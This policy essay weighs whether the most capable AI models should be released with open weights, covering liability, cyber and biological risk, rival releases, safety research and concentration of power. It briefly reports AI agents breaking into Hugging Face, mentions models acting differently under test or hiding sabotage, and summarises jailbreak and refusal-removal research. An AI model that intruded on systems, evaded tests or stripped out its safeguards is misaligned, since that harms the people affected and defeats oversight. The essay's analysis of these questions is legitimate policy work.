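The case for holding the first developer responsible is that only that developer could have tested the model and kept it private, and it profits from the model's popularity. It can also buy insurance, while someone who modifies the model anonymously may have no money. As with repair costs, developers who never pay for harm have less reason to be careful.

The case against liability is that one model can have thousands of derivatives that its developer doesn't control. Unlimited liability for all of them would drive out universities and small companies first, including those whose models add almost no risk. It would also be hard to prove which model caused the harm, since the evidence of ancestry described earlier is often missing.

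Liability for carelessness before release answers much of this objection, because it covers only what the developer could control. Suppose a $2 million test would have halved a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage. Skipping it saves $2 million but adds $5 million of expected harm, so a court could fairly call that careless. A developer that tested modified versions, published its reasoning and acted on the results would have a good defence, even if a stranger later used the model to cause serious harm. Real courts won't know the probability of harm, so they would probably compare the developer's tests with what others in the industry do. That standard is low while so few developers test for malicious fine-tuning.

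Liability is also hard to enforce against foreign developers. An American court can rule against a Chinese company, but the victim may never collect. The EU's directive lets victims claim from the importer when the manufacturer is foreign. This works for physical goods, but when someone downloads a model directly from a website, there may be no importer to sue.

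## Should the most capable models be released with open weights?

Current law leaves most release decisions to developers, and in July 2026 developers began arguing about them in public. Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, and officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on Chinese open models. The best-known critics of open release oppose a ban, and its best-known supporters accept that the world needs closed models too. They disagree about releasing the few models strong enough to help with serious attacks, including what should have to be proved before release and who should have to prove it.

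### The three positions

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter that 25 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed on 24 July. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outsiders who can examine a model will find its faults and improve it. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure" and leave a few companies in charge. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but want protections that respond to demonstrated harm.

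Three days later, Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared security tools. They ask governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (Nvidia, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then told reporters in Washington that American industry needs open weights for security and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers the clearest argument for open models to be that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

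Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent supporter of restraint. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says the company has never advocated a ban. He worries that nobody can withdraw published weights or easily monitor their use, and that wide access to a dangerous ability may help attackers more than defenders. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more specific warning on 17 August. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports his prediction that the next open model would probably speed up cyber threats significantly. He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it.

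A third group would publish powerful models only under certain conditions. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a tiered system in which openness depends on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open, while those above a danger threshold would go only to verified researchers. CFG accepts that some future models may never be safe enough to publish.

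In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the American government to pay for safer open models. The government would promise a fixed sum, paid only on delivery, to any American developer whose open model met preset standards for performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars.

#### Who profits from which answer

Companies' positions mostly match how they make money, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever people run more models. Customers who pay less for models may also have more to spend on hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to closed models, and a free rival of similar quality would force their prices down. In July both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

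But the match isn't perfect. Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days although they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI then warned about GLM-5.3 and, in November, limited its own GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). A company can support open weights in general and still keep a dangerous model closed, and both choices also suit OpenAI's business.

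Amodei says the rules he supports would slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. That is true of rules that exempt weaker models, but a mandatory test could also keep a strong open-weight rival off the market, which would help Anthropic. Supporters of conditional release can also have commercial interests, as Thinking Machines does in hosted fine-tuning.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more in computer security?

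Publishing a model gives attackers and defenders the same tool. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, concludes that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but gives three reasons why that might change. Defenders have to protect all their software and may not be able to afford to run the best models on all of it, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one part. AI that carries out whole attacks could also replace the months of skilled work that sophisticated operations now need. Finally, attackers can tolerate more mistakes, because a failed attack may cost them a few dollars, while a defensive system that wrongly disconnects a hospital does real damage.

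Potter, Guo and colleagues also argued in 2025 that frontier AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Withers thinks developers and governments can still influence the outcome.

Cheap open models can help defenders more than attackers. AISI compared the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Suppose checking a program costs as much as one of these tasks, and a company has 2,000 programs and $5,000 to spend. It could check 400 programs with Claude, or all 2,000 with DeepSeek for $560. An attacker who needs a flaw in only one program could afford either model, so the cheaper one helps the defender more in this example.

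However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and even a few unfixed flaws can be enough for an attacker. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a model could find, and an attacker finds five of them at random. If defenders have fixed 90 of the 100, there is about a 42% chance that at least one of the attacker's five still works. If they have fixed 99, the chance is 5%. The backlog of repairs from Project Glasswing suggests that many volunteer projects are far from fixing 99%.

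Attackers can also use the time between when a fix is published and when users receive it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study of 18 fixes to Firefox, gives a median gap of 19 days. Epoch AI's experiments suggest that GLM-5.3 could build an attack well within that time. Firefox now updates faster, but fixes for business software often take weeks or months to reach users.

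#### The Hugging Face investigation

Supporters of openness often cite what happened in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's account on his blog and highlights its complaint that no usage policy had restricted the attacker. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, analysed more than 17,000 actions and contained the intrusion.

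This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model they control. It is weaker evidence that the most capable models should be open, because GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier and still did the job. Closed providers could also approve defenders in advance, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber. But a large bank will get approval more easily than a clinic with one technician or a volunteer who maintains a free program, and the clinic and the volunteer may need the help more.

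Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. Delangue has a point about repairs to shared software, but those repairs protect only the people who install them.

Equal access may also matter less than who gets the model first. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* describes how Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos to make about 14 months' worth of security fixes in 30 days. Attackers with earlier access could have exploited those flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders may have the advantage. A developer that publishes weights on the day it finishes a model can't give defenders early access.

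#### What has happened since GLM-5.3

In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Claude Mythos would be an "actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. At the end of August, GLM-5.3 made a similar ability available to everyone. In October, researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, reports of hacking increased, and people called the month "Black October". On 30 October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisited Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open in April. Lambert largely stood by the claim, but admitted to being nervous and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

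A rise in disclosed flaws could mean that attackers are winning or that defenders are finding more of them first. A more useful figure would be the number of flaws discovered only because criminals were already exploiting them. If that figure and the losses from break-ins both rose far above their earlier trend during GLM-5.3's first year, and investigators traced many of the attacks to open models, supporters of openness should accept that equal access had favoured attackers. If losses stayed close to the trend while maintainers cleared their backlog, supporters of restraint should accept that the warnings about a model of this strength were too strong.

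Researchers could get an answer sooner with an experiment on copies of real company networks. They could give an attacking team and a defending team the same open model and equal budgets, then compare the number of break-ins with the number when neither team has the model. The defenders would need realistic limits on how fast they can install fixes, or the test would favour them.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more in biology?

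Amodei expects attackers to have a much larger advantage in biology. In the statement published by Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could let someone use widely available materials to quickly make a virus that causes a pandemic. He argues that defending against it would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The first of those vaccines reached the public within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, though supplying the world took much longer. Even a year is slow compared with an outbreak, since cases that double every week grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

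The argument depends on the model removing most of the difficulty of making the virus. Amodei raises this as a worry that tests should settle, and in the laboratory trials described earlier, novices with models from mid-2025 still mostly failed. CFG compares two reports on biological misuse from that period, by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation, which both concluded that an attacker still needed substantial expertise. RAND was more alarmed, partly because it looked at general language models, which it found were approaching expert performance, while the National Academies concentrated on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts. Both reports are limited evidence about the models of late 2026.

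Models also help scientists design vaccines and detect outbreaks, as supporters of openness can point out, and this is a good reason to give scientists capable models. It doesn't require giving everyone detailed knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses. Fairly few people need that knowledge for defence, and most of them work for universities, companies or governments that a developer could check. By contrast, millions of people need to defend computers, and many would never get through a vetting process. Restricting access therefore hinders defenders less in biology than in computer security.

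For biological risks, unlike hacking, a developer can also compromise by releasing a model trained on filtered data. But strong open models don't necessarily come with such precautions, or even with strict refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison.

Waiting for a real attack to settle this would be reckless, so both sides should agree in advance on which laboratory results would count as evidence. If novices using a current open model, stripped of its refusals, completed every stage of a harmless substitute project several times as often as novices who could only search the internet, supporters of openness should agree to keep that ability out of published models. If several large trials found that current models helped novices little, and a filtered model withstood months of work by experts trying to restore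 the missing knowledge, supporters of restraint should drop their biological objection to publishing that model. Much better defences, such as vaccines that reach most people within weeks, would also weaken the case for restraint.

### Does restraint matter if a rival will publish anyway?

After meeting Huang in July, Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee said he wasn't sure the genie could go back in the bottle, The Straits Times reports. Events in 2025 had already given reason for that doubt. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of its release without presenting comparable tests. CFG, where all three work, also notes that Anthropic warned its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of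 helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek freely distributed an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Such benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

Holding a model back can be worthwhile even if a rival publishes a similar one a few months later, but it is worth much less if nobody uses the delay to prepare. Suppose such a model, once public, adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a major disaster. If the rival publishes four months later, the delay avoids about a third of a point. If defenders use those months to make repairs that halve the yearly risk, it also avoids half a point in every following year that the model remains a threat.

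The claim that someone else will publish anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If three companies are about to finish similar models, each can excuse its release by pointing to the other two, although all three could have waited. Coordinating hundreds of developers would be hopeless, but only a few can train models near the frontier. Most of those that publish the strongest models are in China, where a single government could keep them from publishing.

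Leading companies also influence how soon their rivals catch up. Amodei says that Chinese developers have come within a few months of the frontier through distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. Axios reports that American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying. If Amodei is right, a closed model helps produce the next open one, and its developer can slow this by detecting customers who collect answers on a large scale. Nvidia and the other signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and want legal action only against unlawful copying.

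#### Competition between countries

Amodei would block sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He would also try to include China in safety testing, since pandemics threaten China too. His greatest fear, ahead of open release, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the US and use them for war or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so a rule about publishing weights would not stop it.

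Hedlin wants the US to compete with China's open models. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and people around the world will keep using them if the US offers no alternative. Hedlin argues that the US has the researchers and about 75% of the world's computing capacity, so it is well placed to invent safeguards that are hard to remove. It could share these safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The two governments might also find it easier to agree on rules if both had open models to restrict, because an American proposal that affected only Chinese companies would look like an attempt to hold them back.

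This plan would help honest users more than it would hinder criminals. A hospital might switch to a safer American model, but a ransomware gang would choose whichever model helped it most, including an older Chinese one. Nobody yet knows how to give a powerful model safeguards that withstand determined tampering. Paying only on delivery would protect taxpayers if no developer succeeded, but a prize that rewards performance as well as safety could push developers to publish stronger models sooner. Foreign armies could also use an open American model. CFG mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

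People can measure how quickly rivals publish after a developer holds back a model. If rivals always published within weeks, before defenders had repaired much, supporters of restraint should admit that one company's caution achieves almost nothing without an agreement. Supporters of openness should take restraint more seriously if the lag grew after tighter controls on chips or distillation, or if a Chinese developer withheld a model after an American one had done so. The one clear case so far, the head start that defenders got from Mythos Preview, supports restraint.

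### How much safety research needs open weights?

Thinking Machines lists several weaknesses in models' refusals that researchers could discover only because they had the weights. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to find odd strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, so the developers of those models learned about a fault in their own products from research on open ones. OpenAI has also fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss into classifiers that check text against a safety policy.

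Research of this kind can also help attackers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in many models depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity. The result is valuable for building better safeguards, but it is also the basis for many of the "abliterated" models that people now download.

These studies used models with fewer than 100 billion weights, well below the frontier of their time. Much safety research could therefore continue if developers published only weaker or older models. But some problems, such as behaving differently during a test or hiding sabotage, may appear only in the strongest models. Developers of closed models could let outside researchers examine the weights on the company's machines. The company would choose who gets access, however, and it may prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

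Outsiders can also find faults without the weights. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies could then repair their models for every user at once.

The signatories of Nvidia's letter argue that openness improves security by comparing open-weight models with open-source software. A programmer can read the code of Linux, find the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outside scrutiny helps a developer improve its next model, but is less useful for the copies people already have.

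We can't estimate from examples how much research would stop if the strongest models stayed closed. Someone could go through the hundred most-cited safety findings of the past three years and record which ones required weights, how far behind the frontier the models were, and whether access on a company's machines would have been enough. If many important findings needed the weights of a leading model and companies had turned the researchers away, supporters of restraint would have to count that as a serious drawback. If nearly all the work succeeded on older models, supporters of openness would still have a good argument for open models in general, but not for publishing the strongest ones.

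### How should people weigh a small chance of catastrophe?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default. It says they should weigh proven risks against benefits and restrict a model only when its risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. CFG answers that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, because good evidence about rare disasters is hard to get before one happens.

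Estimates of the benefits are also rough. CFG cites estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% to national economies. But it notes that few studies have examined open AI models themselves, so these figures are only an analogy.

People should also compare the risks and benefits of a release with the same baseline. A developer that says a release adds little risk because similar models are already public should accept that it may also add little benefit. Most farmers, schools and small companies that benefit from open models would lose little if the newest one came out six months later.

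Reasonable people can reach different decisions about releasing a model because they estimate the risk differently. As a hypothetical example, suppose that publishing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits beyond what existing open models provide, and that a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The expected harm equals the benefit if the release raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who estimates the increase at 0.1 points would publish the model and someone who estimates it at 0.4 would not, and no current test can determine which estimate is right.

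Because a release is permanent, delaying it can be worthwhile if people learn from the delay. Suppose that a six-month delay would give up $5 billion of the benefits, and that tests in that time would prevent half of the added risk by showing when to cancel the release. If the added risk were 0.2 points, the delay would avoid $5 billion of expected harm, which equals the benefits given up. If it were 0.4 points, the delay would avoid $10 billion. If no test could distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, the delay would only postpone the benefits, unless defenders used it to prepare.

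These sums don't account for who gains and who loses. Users of open models get most of the benefits, while a pandemic would also kill people who had never used AI. Özcan and colleagues add that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models and end open releases altogether. People who want open models to survive therefore also have reason to be careful with the most dangerous ones.

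If models this capable were in public use for several years, and good investigations of serious incidents found no near misses, supporters of restraint should lower their estimate of catastrophic risk. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters. If investigators found that several groups had used open models to get close to a working biological weapon, supporters of default permission should not wait for a completed attack before agreeing to restrictions.

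### Would open weights prevent a concentration of power?

Closed models let a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, decide who may use the best AI. In June, for example, an American order led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Noqta, a technology site, reports that the security researcher Niels Provos cited the overnight loss of Fable 5 when arguing that no political order can revoke open weights. The order did not affect businesses that ran downloaded models on their own machines.

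In a post on X, Amodei replies that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the strongest models need the most computing power. He thinks open weights help somewhat, but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He puts more trust in fair rules and institutions and compares them to courts, which can protect vulnerable people better than mob justice.

Amodei is right that a copy of today's model gives its owner no share in the next one. If Moonshot AI and Z.ai stopped publishing, their users would keep models that slowly fell behind. Open weights therefore protect better against losing access than against being outcompeted. They also keep prices down, since a closed provider that charges too much will lose customers to a free model of nearly the same quality. But institutions can fail as well, and the June order came from a government. People who fear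 that a future government will abuse its control of AI won't be reassured if that government decides which models they may have.

Being careful with irreversible steps is good advice, but it doesn't settle whether the strongest models should be open, because either choice could do permanent harm. Supporters of restraint often treat the permanence of a release as a decisive reason to keep these models closed, to guard against misuse. But concentrated power can also be permanent, if a government or company becomes so strong that nobody can remove it, and people who worry about tyranny may want the models open for that reason.

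The gap between open and closed models also matters. A model four months behind may still give a hospital or a small country some independence from American companies, but it may be of little use against an army or a hacking agency that has the newest one. Publishing slightly older models would therefore preserve much of the protection against high prices and sudden loss of access, but less of the protection against a powerful state.

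Supporters of restraint should give this danger more weight if providers or governments begin cutting off critics, competitors or whole countries from closed models, and those cut off have no good open alternative. Supporters of openness should reconsider if strong open models stay freely available for years while the same few companies and governments still gain a growing share of the world's computing power, revenue and military strength.
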